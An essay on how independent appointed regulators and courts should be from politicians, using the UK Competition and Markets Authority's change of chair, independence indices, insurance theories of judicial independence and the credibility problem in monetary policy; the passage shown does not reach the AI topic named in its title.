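# How independent should appointed regulators be from the politicians who appoint them? Theory, evidence and the case of advanced AI

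## What does it mean for a regulator to be independent of politicians?

An independent regulator is a public body that writes or enforces rules for an industry without elected politicians running it from day to day. Typical examples are competition authorities, energy regulators and financial supervisors, and central banks are similar. Such bodies were once found mainly in the United States and in a few sectors such as finance. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) observe in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that they are now common in all countries. Politicians still create these bodies, usually choose their heads, and can change the laws that govern them. A regulator's independence is therefore always partial, and its degree depends on a few specific powers.

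The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which rules on large mergers in the United Kingdom and enforces consumer law, shows how those powers work. Under Schedule 4 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, a single minister, the Secretary of State, appoints the chair for at most five years. The same minister may remove the chair only for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out the duties of the post. Marcus Bokkerink was chair from 7 September 2022 to 21 January 2025, according to his official biography, *Marcus Bokkerink*. He took the post under a Conservative government and left it under Labour, after less than half of a five-year term.

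The BBC reported in *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* that ministers had ousted Bokkerink because the CMA had not convinced them that it was focused enough on growth. Formally, he resigned and the Secretary of State accepted his resignation, according to the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said he had seen the need to "make way for somebody who does share the mission", according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). A difference over strategy is not one of the three grounds for dismissal. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, took over as interim chair.

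The minister in this example is a political principal, meaning an elected official or body (such as a president, a minister or a legislature) that appoints a regulator and can try to direct it. The three-grounds rule is a form of insulation, meaning a legal or practical limit on the principal's power to direct, pay, review or dismiss the regulator. The powers that the minister keeps, such as choosing the chair and setting the chair's pay, are retained control. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. A government can therefore give up much of its control and still leave the regulator accountable.

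### The levers

Appointment probably matters most, because a minister who picks a like-minded chair has little need to instruct them afterwards. One minister picks the CMA's chair. Elsewhere the whole cabinet, parliament or some mixture chooses, and each added participant makes it harder to install a loyalist. The British parliament's Business and Trade Committee questioned Gurr before his permanent appointment (the transcript is *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026)), but the recommendations it then made did not bind ministers, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*.

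A long term of office lets a regulator outlast the government that made the appointment, but a regulator who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. At the Competition and Markets Authority, a panel of outside experts takes the final decisions on the most serious merger cases. Panel members serve for up to eight years and, unlike the chair, cannot be reappointed. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) explain that the prospect of re-appointment should not influence their decisions.

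If members' terms are staggered to end in different years, no government can replace a whole board at once. This protection is lost when many terms end together. The BBC noted that 11 of the panel's 33 members were due to leave in 2025 alone, which left one government to fill a third of the seats. Ministers later proposed to replace the panel with sub-committees of the CMA's board, though Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) describes the bill to do so as apparently shelved.

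How much a fixed term protects an official depends on the grounds for removal. Removal protection, the subject of the US Supreme Court's decision of June 2026, is a rule that an official can be removed only for stated causes. People can still disagree about what counts as a failure of duty, and the rule doesn't prevent a minister from asking for a resignation and getting it.

Budgets can constrain a regulator even if its leaders keep their jobs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) needs a minister's approval for the number of staff it employs. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA's digital markets unit was planned to have 200 people but had 62, 16% fewer than in January 2025. This is not evidence of political pressure, since the chair of the MPs' committee attributed the authority's wider staff cuts to a budgeting error, but it does show how much enforcement depends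 on the budget. Some regulators are instead funded by fees from the firms they regulate, which reduces the finance ministry's control but makes the regulators depend on those firms for money.

Politicians may also have the power to instruct a regulator. British ministers issue a "strategic steer" that sets out how the CMA should weigh growth, consumer protection and other aims, and the CMA decides cases within it. The steer issued after Gurr's arrival made economic growth the overriding priority. Ministers have since proposed that changes to the CMA's main guidance documents should need their approval, which the CMA opposed. Guidance is more specific than a steer but more general than a decision in a single case.

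A veto applies after the regulator has made its decision. Christensen, Sitter and Sørensen (2005), in *Market Reform and Controversial Regulatory Administration*, ask whether the final appeal should go to a minister or a judge. A judge normally considers whether the regulator kept within the law, while a minister can also consider whether the government likes the result. In Britain, many appeals against economic regulators, such as the water regulator, go instead to the CMA, which is itself a regulator. Mondaq's *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms To The Competition Redress And Enforcement Landscape* (2026) describes a July 2026 government consultation on moving those appeals elsewhere.

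Finally, a regulator's independence depends on the breadth of its legal mandate, meaning both the powers it has and how much the law leaves it to weigh. A body that can only advise may have little influence even if its chair cannot be removed and it has its own income. A central bank with a fixed inflation target has few goals to choose between, and anyone can see when it misses the target. A regulator with duties to competition, consumers and growth must trade them off, and each trade-off gives ministers an opportunity to press for the outcome they prefer.

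### Measuring the degree

A government can set one of these levers tight and another loose, so a yes-or-no label fits badly. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi turned the settings into a number. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, sent questionnaires to officials about the written rules governing 106 regulators, spread over seventeen West European countries and seven sectors. He grouped the answers into five dimensions: the status of the agency's head (H), the status of its management board (B), its relationship with government and parliament (R), its financial and organisational autonomy (F), and its regulatory powers (P). Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and each dimension has the same weight:

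Formal independence = 0.20 × (H + B + R + F + P)

The average regulator scored 0.41 and the highest 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating instead of a separate agency. Sweden's pharmaceuticals regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44.

The CMA did not exist in 2005, but anyone can apply Gilardi's table to the law on its chair. These are the six questions in the first dimension.

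| Question | Answer worth 0 | Answer worth 1 | CMA chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of office | No fixed term | Over 8 years | 5 years: 0.60 |
| Who appoints? | One or two ministers | The management board | One minister: 0.00 |
| Dismissal | At the appointer's discretion | Impossible | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| Other government offices | Allowed, or no specific rule | Forbidden | No general ban: 0.00 |
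| Renewal | More than once | Never | No limit: 0.00 |
| Independence a formal requirement for the post? | No | Yes | No: 0.00 |

If the six answers count equally, the chair scores 1.27 ÷ 6, or 0.21. Ordinary board members hold office on much the same terms and score the same, so the first two dimensions together add about 0.08 of a possible 0.40 to the CMA's total. The fourth row is a judgement call because CMA members may not sit in the House of Commons, and a coder who read that as a ban on government office would enter 1, raising the chair's score to 0.38.

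If the chair had the merger panel's eight-year, non-renewable term, the score for this dimension would rise from 0.21 to 0.41, even if the same minister still made the appointment. Letting the minister dismiss the chair at will would lower the overall index by only about 0.02. That seems far too little for a change that could make every other protection of the chair worthless, and it happens because the index weights all items equally.

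Other coding choices are also open to dispute. The scale gives no credit for staggered terms but a full point for funding from industry fees, although these may replace dependence on politicians with dependence on industry. Duties to report to government or parliament lower the score, so the ideal agency on this scale would answer to nobody, which is not what most advocates of independence want. Gilardi and Maggetti concede that the scheme is somewhat arbitrary. They point to an alternative by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, who derived their measure from statistical patterns in the data and got scores that correlate quite strongly with Gilardi's. This offers some reassurance about how the scores are calculated, but not about whether the written rules describe what happens in practice.

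### Independence on paper and in practice

The index measures only formal independence, the insulation written into law. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides without political direction. To measure it, Maggetti looked at factors such as how often regulators and politicians meet, how often people move between regulation and politics, how partisan appointments are, and how much politicians influence the budget. Gilardi and Maggetti plot his results for sixteen European regulators against their formal scores, and the two are only weakly related. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority came out more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator came out less so.

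Across the sixteen agencies, each full point of formal independence is associated with a 0.37-point rise in actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal scores account for about 5% of the variation. With so few agencies, the estimate is compatible with both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. The mismatches at individual agencies are more convincing evidence that independence in law neither guarantees actual independence nor is required for it.

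Openness can make a regulator more independent in practice than it is in law. Kenneth Clarke, a Conservative finance minister in the 1990s, began publishing the minutes of his meetings with the Bank of England, so that everybody could see when he overruled its advice. Christensen and colleagues report that he later argued this mattered more than the formal independence his Labour successor granted in 1997. Clarke was comparing his own decision with a rival's, so his claim calls for some caution, but publishing a regulator's advice plausibly does make it harder to overrule.

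The CMA shows that a regulator can be less independent in practice than in law. The chair's legal protection against removal stayed intact, but he left anyway. Gurr, the next chair, told the Business and Trade Committee that he had seen no interference in individual decisions in his first year, and he may well be right. The merger figures cannot settle the question, since by his count the CMA blocked only one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in early 2026. But even if no minister intervenes, a regulator can become less independent in practice if its chair remembers how the previous one left.

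### Independent in what, and from whom?

Research on central banks distinguishes the freedom to choose goals, such as an inflation target, from the freedom to choose the means of meeting them. If a bank can choose only the means, the government sets the target and the bank sets interest rates as it sees fit. Gurr's defence of the CMA's position relies on the same distinction. He objected to treating independence as "very binary" and argued that elected ministers should set the framework and experts should decide the cases.

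The distinction between setting goals and choosing means is harder to maintain for a competition authority than for a central bank. When the committee's chair asked about an investment that would help growth but also concentrate a market, Gurr answered that the CMA should seek as much investment as possible without harming competition or consumers. If the steer is interpreted this way, it changes little in a hard case. A CMA chair who gave growth more weight could decide the same merger differently and still claim to be choosing only the means.

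Independence from politicians is also separate from independence from industry. A regulator may be free of ministers and still be captured, meaning that it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore list separate indicators for each relationship. Bokkerink's parting warning against "short term expediency or vested interests" covered both. Gurr worked at Amazon until 2020, and told MPs that he had sold his shares on becoming interim chair. He has since reportedly stepped aside from any decision on whether to investigate Amazon under the digital markets rules. Limits on a minister's power of dismissal would not address this kind of conflict of interest.

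### Whose preferred degree?

The government that decides how independent a regulator will be has its own interests in the choice. Insulating the regulator reduces the government's own control, but it also reduces its successors' control, which is useful if it dislikes what they would do. Gilardi argues that a party therefore gains most when it expects to lose office and stay out for a long time, while one that expects to return quickly is mainly constraining itself. He cites an account of British telecoms reform under Margaret Thatcher, in which Conservative leaders wanted independent regulators partly so that Labour could not easily take them over. Christensen and colleagues add another motive, which is to blur responsibility for risky decisions.

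Unlike the incumbent, voters care about how well the regulator decides over the whole period, because they live under it whichever party is in office. Christensen and colleagues sketch a benchmark in which voters know they cannot follow each regulation but do understand institutions, and parties compete by offering them the design that yields the best social and economic results. Such voters might want more insulation than the incumbent does, to prevent favours before an election, or less, if a departing government is locking in a policy they have just rejected.

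People who voted Labour for a change of economic policy may have seen Bokkerink, a Conservative appointee, as an obstacle, but people who wanted merger decisions kept clear of lobbying lost a safeguard when he left. The Labour government did not let him finish his term, yet Gurr's five-year term runs to 2031, past the next general election, so Labour now has an interest in any successor government letting Gurr finish his. The degree of independence that suits the government in office can change with its electoral prospects, even when the degree that would serve voters best has not changed.

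## Why would a government create courts or agencies that it cannot control?

Economists who asked why a government would limit its own control as well as its successors' began with judges, who were insulated from politicians earlier than regulators were and are usually better protected. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal judges serve for life and forbids Congress to cut their pay. The usual explanation is that somebody has to enforce the constitution against politicians. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, found this unconvincing, because English judges are also independent but do not strike down acts of Parliament. They argued that politicians benefit from having judges they cannot direct.

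### Judges who keep old bargains alive

Landes and Posner assume that interest groups buy laws with campaign contributions, votes, promises of future favours and sometimes bribes. A private buyer can sue a seller who fails to deliver, but a group that has paid for a law cannot sue if the next legislature repeals it. In 1938 the American airline industry obtained a law that supported monopoly prices and kept new competitors out. The airlines would have paid much less for it if they had expected Congress to repeal it within a year or two.

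Interest groups that pay for a law want it to last. Legislative procedure provides some of that durability, since a repeal needs a majority, time and the cooperation of committees. But if judges obeyed the current legislature, it could undo a law without repealing it. Suppose dairy producers persuade Congress to put a heavy tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine makers offer Congress more to remove it. Obedient judges could refuse to enforce the tax, or could read the law so narrowly that it hardly applied. Independent judges prevent this by applying the law as its makers understood it. The dairy producers can then expect many years of benefit, and they will pay the enacting politicians in advance for those years.

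Landes and Posner put numbers on the difference. Let R be the group's benefit in each period, i the interest rate, p the chance in each period that the judges let the law stand, and T the number of periods. The most a group would pay is:

One-period law = R / (1 + i)

T-period law = Rp / (1 + i − p) × [1 − (p / (1 + i))^T]

If a law yields a benefit of 110 per period and the interest rate is 10%, a law that is certain to last one period and then lapse is worth 100. A law that could last ten periods, but that judges have a 20% chance of nullifying in each period, is worth about 281, even though they will more likely than not have nullified it within four. Landes and Posner calculate that the risk of nullification would have to reach 45–50% per period before the longer-lived law lost its advantage.

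The actual risk looks tiny by comparison. Between 1789 and 1972, according to Landes and Posner, the Supreme Court held 97 of more than 38,000 acts of Congress unconstitutional, in whole or in part. It struck down only 38 of them within four years of enactment, before the buyers had enjoyed most of the benefit. Landes and Posner acknowledge that this count leaves out laws that judges weakened by interpretation and laws that Congress never passed because it expected to lose in court. Judges therefore obstruct lawmakers more than the 97 cases imply, though probably not enough to refute the argument.

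It is harder to explain why a later Congress would tolerate judges who keep enforcing its predecessors' deals, when it could cut the courts' budgets, narrow their jurisdiction or create new judgeships and fill them with allies. Landes and Posner answer that damage to the courts hurts everyone who uses them, including the groups to which the current Congress has just sold laws. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, object that this ignores collective action problems among both legislators and judges. Legislators may not protect the courts even if the legislature as a whole would gain, because each one who refrains from bullying the courts gives up something now, while the benefit of a trustworthy judiciary goes mostly to other legislators, many of them not yet elected. Similarly, a single judge who enforces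 a law she dislikes does very little to protect the courts' reputation.

### How much independence would an incumbent choose?

Landes and Posner expected the value of independent judges to vary. Where legislators hold their seats for decades, interest groups can rely on the legislators and need independent judges less. *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?* (Hanssen 2004) focuses on this variation and examines what degree of independence would suit the politicians in office. Independent courts make policy harder to change later, which protects the incumbent's policy after an election defeat. But they may also make policy of their own, which the incumbent has to accept.

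A simplified example shows how the two effects balance. It is an illustration and not Hanssen's own algebra. Let q be the incumbent's chance of keeping office and V the value it places on its policy. Let s be the degree of independence, from 0 to 1, and suppose that s is also the chance that the policy survives if the incumbent loses. Independence costs the incumbent c·s²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The incumbent's expected payoff is:

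qV + (1 − q)sV − c·s²/2

A little more independence adds (1 − q)V to the benefit and c·s to the cost. The two are equal at s = (1 − q)V/c, which is the incumbent's best choice as long as it does not exceed 1. With c = 10, the results are:

| Chance of keeping office (q) | Best s if V = 10 | Best s if V = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

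A government with a 90% chance of re-election wants very little independence, which raises its payoff only from 9 to 9.05. With a 50% chance, partial independence raises the payoff from 5 to 6.25. Complete independence (s = 1) would bring that payoff back down to 5, so even a government that may well lose prefers partial independence.

The last column represents a country where the parties want similar things. V is the loss the incumbent would suffer if its opponents replaced its policy with theirs, so V is small when the two policies are nearly the same. Political uncertainty, the chance that an opponent will win office and undo present policy, therefore matters only to the extent that the parties disagree.

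Hanssen tested these two predictions on the judicial institutions of the American states. In the second half of the twentieth century, Texas and Alabama made the judges of their highest courts run for re-election under a party label. Other states held elections without party labels. In Virginia the legislature decided whether judges kept their seats, and in New Jersey the governor did. Missouri and many others used the "merit plan", in which a commission nominates candidates, the governor picks one, and voters later decide only whether the judge should stay. Reformers promoted the merit plan to free judges from party politics. Hanssen found that the institutions most favourable to independence were in the states where the parties competed most closely and their platforms differed most, as the model predicts.

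He later shared his data, and a 2015 reanalysis of 1,007 observations of states between 1950 and 1990 reproduced his results, which are strongest for partisan judicial elections. States were more likely to have these elections where one party held a larger share of the legislature (coefficient 0.67, standard error 0.31) and less likely where the parties shared power more evenly (−0.70, standard error 0.31). For the merit plan, the same two measures have the expected signs but are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimates for the distance between the parties' policies are also weak. The evidence therefore links close competition to the absence of the most partisan system, but falls somewhat short of showing a general link between competition and independence.

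The reanalysis then divided the states by how conservative their residents were. In conservative states Hanssen's pattern became stronger, with the coefficient on the size of the majority rising to 1.07. In liberal states the coefficient was −0.43, which would mean that secure majorities there were less inclined to use partisan elections. But that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.25, and it was almost exactly zero when the reanalysis divided the states at the median instead. The safer reading is that Hanssen's result comes mainly from conservative states, though it may reverse in liberal ones.

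One possible reason is that some parties value independent courts for their own sake. If the incumbent in the worked example gains an extra benefit of 10s from independence itself, with V and c still at 10, its best choice is s = 1 whatever its chance of re-election, so closer competition cannot raise s any further. This would explain the lack of an effect in liberal states, but not a reversed effect.

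States may also have changed their courts for reasons unrelated to the incumbent's electoral prospects. *Deciding the Deciders* (Marcin, 2015) found that the choices of neighbouring states helped to predict the adoption of partisan elections, non-partisan elections and the merit plan, while conditions inside a state had no such consistent influence. Lawyers' groups also campaigned for the merit plan, and *On the politics of judicial selection* (Hanssen, 2002) traced their support to self-interest. A governor who signed such a reform may have been copying a neighbouring state or pleasing the bar, with little thought of losing the next election.

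### Independence as insurance

Outside the United States, political scientists call the same idea the insurance theory. A government accepts courts that sometimes rule against it because they also give it some protection when it is in opposition. *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (Ramseyer 1994) compares the United States with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed almost without interruption from 1955 to 1993. American parties expected to alternate in office and left federal judges alone. Japan's ruling party did not expect to lose power, and Ramseyer argued that it influenced judges through their postings and promotions. Other scholars of Japan dispute how much politicians steered those careers.

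Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applied the theory to the writing of constitutions. South Korea's main factions negotiated a new constitution in 1987, when none of them could be sure of winning the presidency, and they set up a constitutional court that became powerful. In Taiwan, a single party dominated the transition to democracy and had less reason to want a strong court. The theory ought to work best for constitutions, because the politicians who write them know less about who will govern next than an ordinary government designing a regulator, which generally has opinion polls.

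If governments create independent courts as insurance against losing office, they should want more independence when they are more likely to lose and when losing would hurt them more. Statistical work on 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006 measured the likelihood by the strength of the opposition in the legislature. It multiplied this by one plus the share of the country's past leaders who had suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office. Courts were more independent in practice where the product was higher. If fear of prosecution explains much of this relationship, it will not carry over to regulators, because an independent judge can protect a former president from a political trial, but an independent energy regulator can protect only the former president's energy policy.

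*Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) offers a different reason why competition and independence go together. In its model, three legislators decide whether to vote for a reform, and voting for it takes effort or makes them less popular. A legislator will vote for it only if the reform is likely to pass and she is likely to be in office afterwards to take the credit. Stiffer competition for seats makes both less likely, and a court that favours the reform then brings it about instead. The paper's American example is the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress in 2009, yet a bill to repeal the act died in a subcommittee despite having 120 co-sponsors. The Supreme Court struck down parts of the act in 2013.

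In data on democracies, Boston and colleagues found more actual independence where more parties divided the legislature and where more seats changed hands. Electoral volatility, which they used as a proxy for the insurance motive, did not reliably predict independence. They do not count this as evidence against the insurance theory, and volatility is a rough measure of whether a government expects to lose. But their explanation weakens the common inference that independent courts were planned, since a divided legislature may have them simply because it cannot agree on how to restrain them. Hanssen's evidence is less vulnerable to this objection because he studied formal institutions that somebody had to adopt.

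Political competition can also make courts less independent. A government that fears defeat has more to gain than a secure one from a favorable ruling now, especially in a dispute about the election itself. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* compares court decisions in Russia and Ukraine on who could register as a candidate for parliament. Ukraine's politics were more competitive, but its courts were less independent. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison shows that the insurance theory assumes a threatened incumbent will accept independent courts as protection after losing office instead of using the courts to avoid losing.

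### Why would the next government keep the bargain?

An independent court can protect a party that has lost power only if the new government respects the court's independence. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, explains why it might. Rival parties that expect to keep alternating in power can use an independent court to restrain both of them. Each obeys the court when in office so that the other will do the same. In his model, the arrangement lasts only if politics is competitive enough, the judges' doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are averse to risk and care enough about the future.

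Another invented example, again much simpler than the original model, shows why each condition matters. Two parties divide 100 units of benefit in every term. The governing party takes all 100 if there is no independent court, but only 70 if there is one, leaving 30 for the opposition. Each party values an amount at its square root, so it is averse to risk and gains more from going from 0 to 30 than from 70 to 100. If each party is equally likely to govern, its expected value per term is 6.9 with the court and 5 without it. By defying the court, the governing party would gain 1.6 in the current term but lose an expected 1.9 in every later term, assuming that neither party obeys the court again after a breach. It will therefore obey as long as it values each term at least 46% as highly as the one before.

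If one party wins 90% of elections, it can expect 9 per term without the court and 8.1 with it, so it will not keep the bargain however patient it is. A party indifferent to risk won't keep it even if it wins half of elections, because both arrangements give it 50 units on average and defying the court would bring an extra 30 now. Immoderate judges can destroy the arrangement too. If they pursued their own aims at the parties' expense and left the government with 45 and the opposition with 5, each party would expect only 4.5 per term and would do better without the court. Stephenson found support for his main hypotheses in a preliminary empirical test, but he compared countries with one another rather than following each one as its politics became more or less competitive.

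Governments sometimes break the bargain. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how Polish politicians took control of the country's Constitutional Tribunal by changing appointments and statutes and by refusing to publish its decisions. The classic American case is Franklin Roosevelt's plan in the 1930s to add justices to the US Supreme Court. More recently, the legislatures of Arizona and Georgia enlarged their states' highest courts, which many observers saw as an attempt to shift the ideological balance. The existing judges kept their seats. Protection against dismissal does little to preserve a court's majority if politicians can add members, and the same is true of a regulator's board.

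Voters may also restrain a government that would like to defy the courts. *Court of Public Opinion* (Stephenson 2003) models voters who know less about policy than the government does, and shows when they would force it to cede power to judges. What voters gain from officials they cannot remove is a separate question. For example, a government that has just sold dairy producers a tax on margarine has good reason to want independent judges who will uphold it, but people who buy margarine would be better off without them. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modelled what voters gain from such judges, and *Judicial Independence and Social Welfare* (Gilbert 2014) also considers independence from the standpoint of society.

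### From courts to agencies

Landes and Posner called regulatory agencies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, a "dependent" judiciary, in contrast to the courts. Their members served limited terms and left quickly, and Congress could use the budget to monitor a single-industry agency more easily than it could monitor the courts. Landes and Posner therefore expected Congress to create agencies when judges were hostile to its laws, as in the New Deal of the 1930s. They also expected it to let courts review the agencies' decisions, so that an agency eager to please the current Congress would not stray too far from the original deal. On this account, an agency protects a policy from later politicians only if courts supervise it.

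Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed a theory of control by procedure in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). They begin with the difficulty of correcting an agency after it has acted. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, the House of Representatives prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7. They pass a law that they all expect to produce 5, but the agency issues rules at 7. Both chambers would like to return to 5, but the president can veto the correction. The agency can depart from the agreement and choose any rule between 3 and 7 without risking reversal by a new law, because at least one of the three will prefer that rule to any replacement the others propose.

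The coalition that writes the law can reduce this danger by deciding in advance how the agency must work. It can require the agency to publish proposals, accept comments and give reasons that a court can review. It can also decide who has to prove what. An American drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, required the government to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Neither rule determines the decision on a particular product, but the drug rule favours patients worried about safety and the chemicals rule favoured manufacturers.

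Procedures like these keep working after the politicians who wrote them have left office. They slow down new politicians who want the agency to change course, and they give the groups that backed the original law the information and legal standing to object. The coalition gets both control and insulation, because it has built its preferences into the agency and no longer needs to give instructions. How well this works depends on the political system. American procedures last partly because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to change them, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. The same procedures would be less durable in Britain, where a government with a secure majority can amend a regulator's founding statute much more easily.

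Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that the results are often bad. A group in power knows that its opponents may later run the agency, so it is reluctant to give the agency wide discretion, even though discretion would help its own people do the job well. Instead, it writes detailed rules, deadlines and criteria into the law, and these hamper friendly officials as well as hostile ones. Its opponents also usually have enough votes to demand concessions, which they use to weaken the agency.

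One of Moe's cases is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Consumer groups wanted a separate commission whose members served fixed terms, to protect it from an unsympathetic president. They got one, but the law also required it to invite outside bodies to draft safety standards, which gave industry a large part in writing them and slowed the work. Congress removed this procedure in 1981. We cannot tell from a few case histories how common such designs are, but this one shows that an agency's formal independence and its ability to do its job can conflict.

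In the worked example, the only drawback of independence was that insulated officials might make policy the government dislikes. Moe's argument implies that insulating a policy may also reduce its value, V. A safety standard that a future government cannot change is worth little if it takes ten years to write. A government that accounts for this should insulate the policy less than the formula implies.

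Rui de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) examines which governments would protect their policies from later change even though doing so makes them less effective. In its model, two groups compete repeatedly for office. If both expect to govern often, each may do better to leave its policies open to change, provided the other does the same. Both then have more effective policies, and neither returns to office unable to change what the other did. A group that rarely wins has much less to gain from this arrangement because it will spend most of its time in opposition, so it protects its policies as much as it can while in office.

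This changes the prediction about close elections, because in the worked example a government with a 10% chance of keeping office would choose far more insulation (s = 0.9) than one with even odds. Hanssen found the most independence where competition was tightest. Both results can hold if rivals in a close contest each have a moderate reason to insulate, while the weaker party in a lopsided system rarely gets to write the rules. The greatest insulation should then come from governments that win unexpectedly and do not expect to win again. Gilardi has tested whether political uncertainty explains the formal independence of European regulators.

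### How regulators differ from judges

The theory was first applied to judges, and some of the reasons it is plausible for them do not apply to regulators. Judges wait for someone to bring a case and mostly apply rules that others have made, whereas regulators choose which firms to investigate and often also write the rules. An incumbent who insulates a regulator therefore gives up more control over policy than one who insulates a court, and has more to fear from an appointee with different aims.

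Courts and regulators also differ in what happens when they do nothing. A contract or a property right can remain in force for years without any action by the courts, because people expect a judge to enforce it if necessary, whereas safety inspections require continuous work. Landes and Posner give the American ban on alcohol as an example of a law that needed constant enforcement. Its supporters had secured a constitutional amendment, the most durable form of law available, but later Congresses would not pay for enough prosecutors, judges and customs inspectors. The ban was ineffective well before its repeal in 1933. A government that wants a regulator's work to continue after it leaves office must protect the regulator's budget as well as the people in charge.

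Politicians also risk less by retaliating against a regulator than against a court. A legislature that cuts the courts' funding delays divorces, debt claims and criminal trials, which annoys people with no stake in the dispute. If it cuts the funding of a body that supervises one industry, few people outside that industry will notice, and the firms inside it may welcome the cut. In Stephenson's account, parties keep their bargain partly because both will need the same courts later, but they are less likely to both need the same regulator.

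In the worked example, these differences raise c and reduce the protection that each unit of independence provides. Suppose a regulator's wider powers double c from 10 to 20, and a hostile successor's control of the budget halves the protection. If the incumbent has an even chance of re-election and V stays at 10, the incumbent's best s falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The figures are invented, but the direction of the change is probably right for a body that writes broad rules and relies on an annual grant. It is less clear for a body such as the CMA's merger panel, whose members decide individual cases under a legal test written by others. Their work is much like a judge's, and a government can give them a judge's protections without giving up much control over policy.

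## When does giving up control make a government's promises believable?

A government certain to win the next election has no successor to guard against, but it may still want a regulator it cannot direct. Investors, workers and firms have to decide now whether to believe what the government says it will do later, and sometimes they have good reason not to.

Suppose a private water company spends £100 million a year to supply a city. A new treatment plant would last ten years, cost the equivalent of £30 million a year, including a normal return for investors, and reduce the company's other costs to £50 million a year. The minister who sets water prices promises to let the company collect £80 million a year if it builds the plant. Customers' bills would fall by a fifth, and the investors would get their money back.

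Once the plant is built, the company cannot move or sell it, so it will keep supplying water at any price that covers its £50 million of running costs. The minister can therefore cut the company's income to that level, which saves customers another £30 million a year and probably wins votes. But investors can foresee this, so they refuse to build. Customers go on paying £100 million, £20 million more than if the investors had believed the promise.

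This is the credibility problem, or time inconsistency, in which a government has an incentive to break a promise once others have relied on it. The minister would be better off without the power to cut the price, because that power keeps investors away.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its general form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They called a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. They showed that such a policy usually produces worse results than the best policy a government could commit to in advance, because people's earlier decisions depend on what they expect the government to do.

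One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A government that does what is best once the houses are there ignores how the predictability of that response affected people's decision to build them.

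Patents pose the same problem. After someone has invented a product, society gains most if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would get fewer inventions in future. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously recommend doing so, although economists routinely gave the equivalent advice about inflation and unemployment.

The argument requires only that people know something about how policymakers respond to events, not that they forecast policy perfectly. It also applies to governments that are neither selfish nor short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints about government are easy to explain when the ruler is greedy or citizens want different things. Kydland and Prescott's result is surprising because the problem arises even when all households are identical.

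Their remedy was to bind the government to a rule. A rule that fixed the water price for ten years would reassure investors, but it could not allow for an unforeseen drought or jump in energy prices. Kenneth Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, adds that a vague exception for emergencies invites abuse, while a detailed list of exceptions makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government is complying. For monetary policy, he had already proposed leaving the decision open but giving it to somebody with different priorities.

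### How conservative should a central banker be?

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The simplest version of the argument uses two equations. Society's loss in a given year is:

Loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, k is the output the government would like, and λ is the weight society puts on output. Output depends on whether inflation turns out higher than people expected:

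y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here πᵉ is expected inflation, and ε is a shock, such as a change in oil prices, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If prices rise faster than workers expected when their wages were fixed, labour becomes cheaper and firms produce more. Because k is above zero, the government is always tempted to create such a surprise.

The government first appoints a central banker, who puts weight m on output where society puts λ. People then form their expectations and sign wage contracts. The shock arrives, and the central banker chooses inflation to minimise π² + m(y − k)². The best choice is:

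π = m(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + m)

People know m, so they can work out what inflation will be on average. Taking the average of both sides gives πᵉ = mk, and putting this back into the equations gives:

π = mk − mε / (1 + m)

y = ε / (1 + m)

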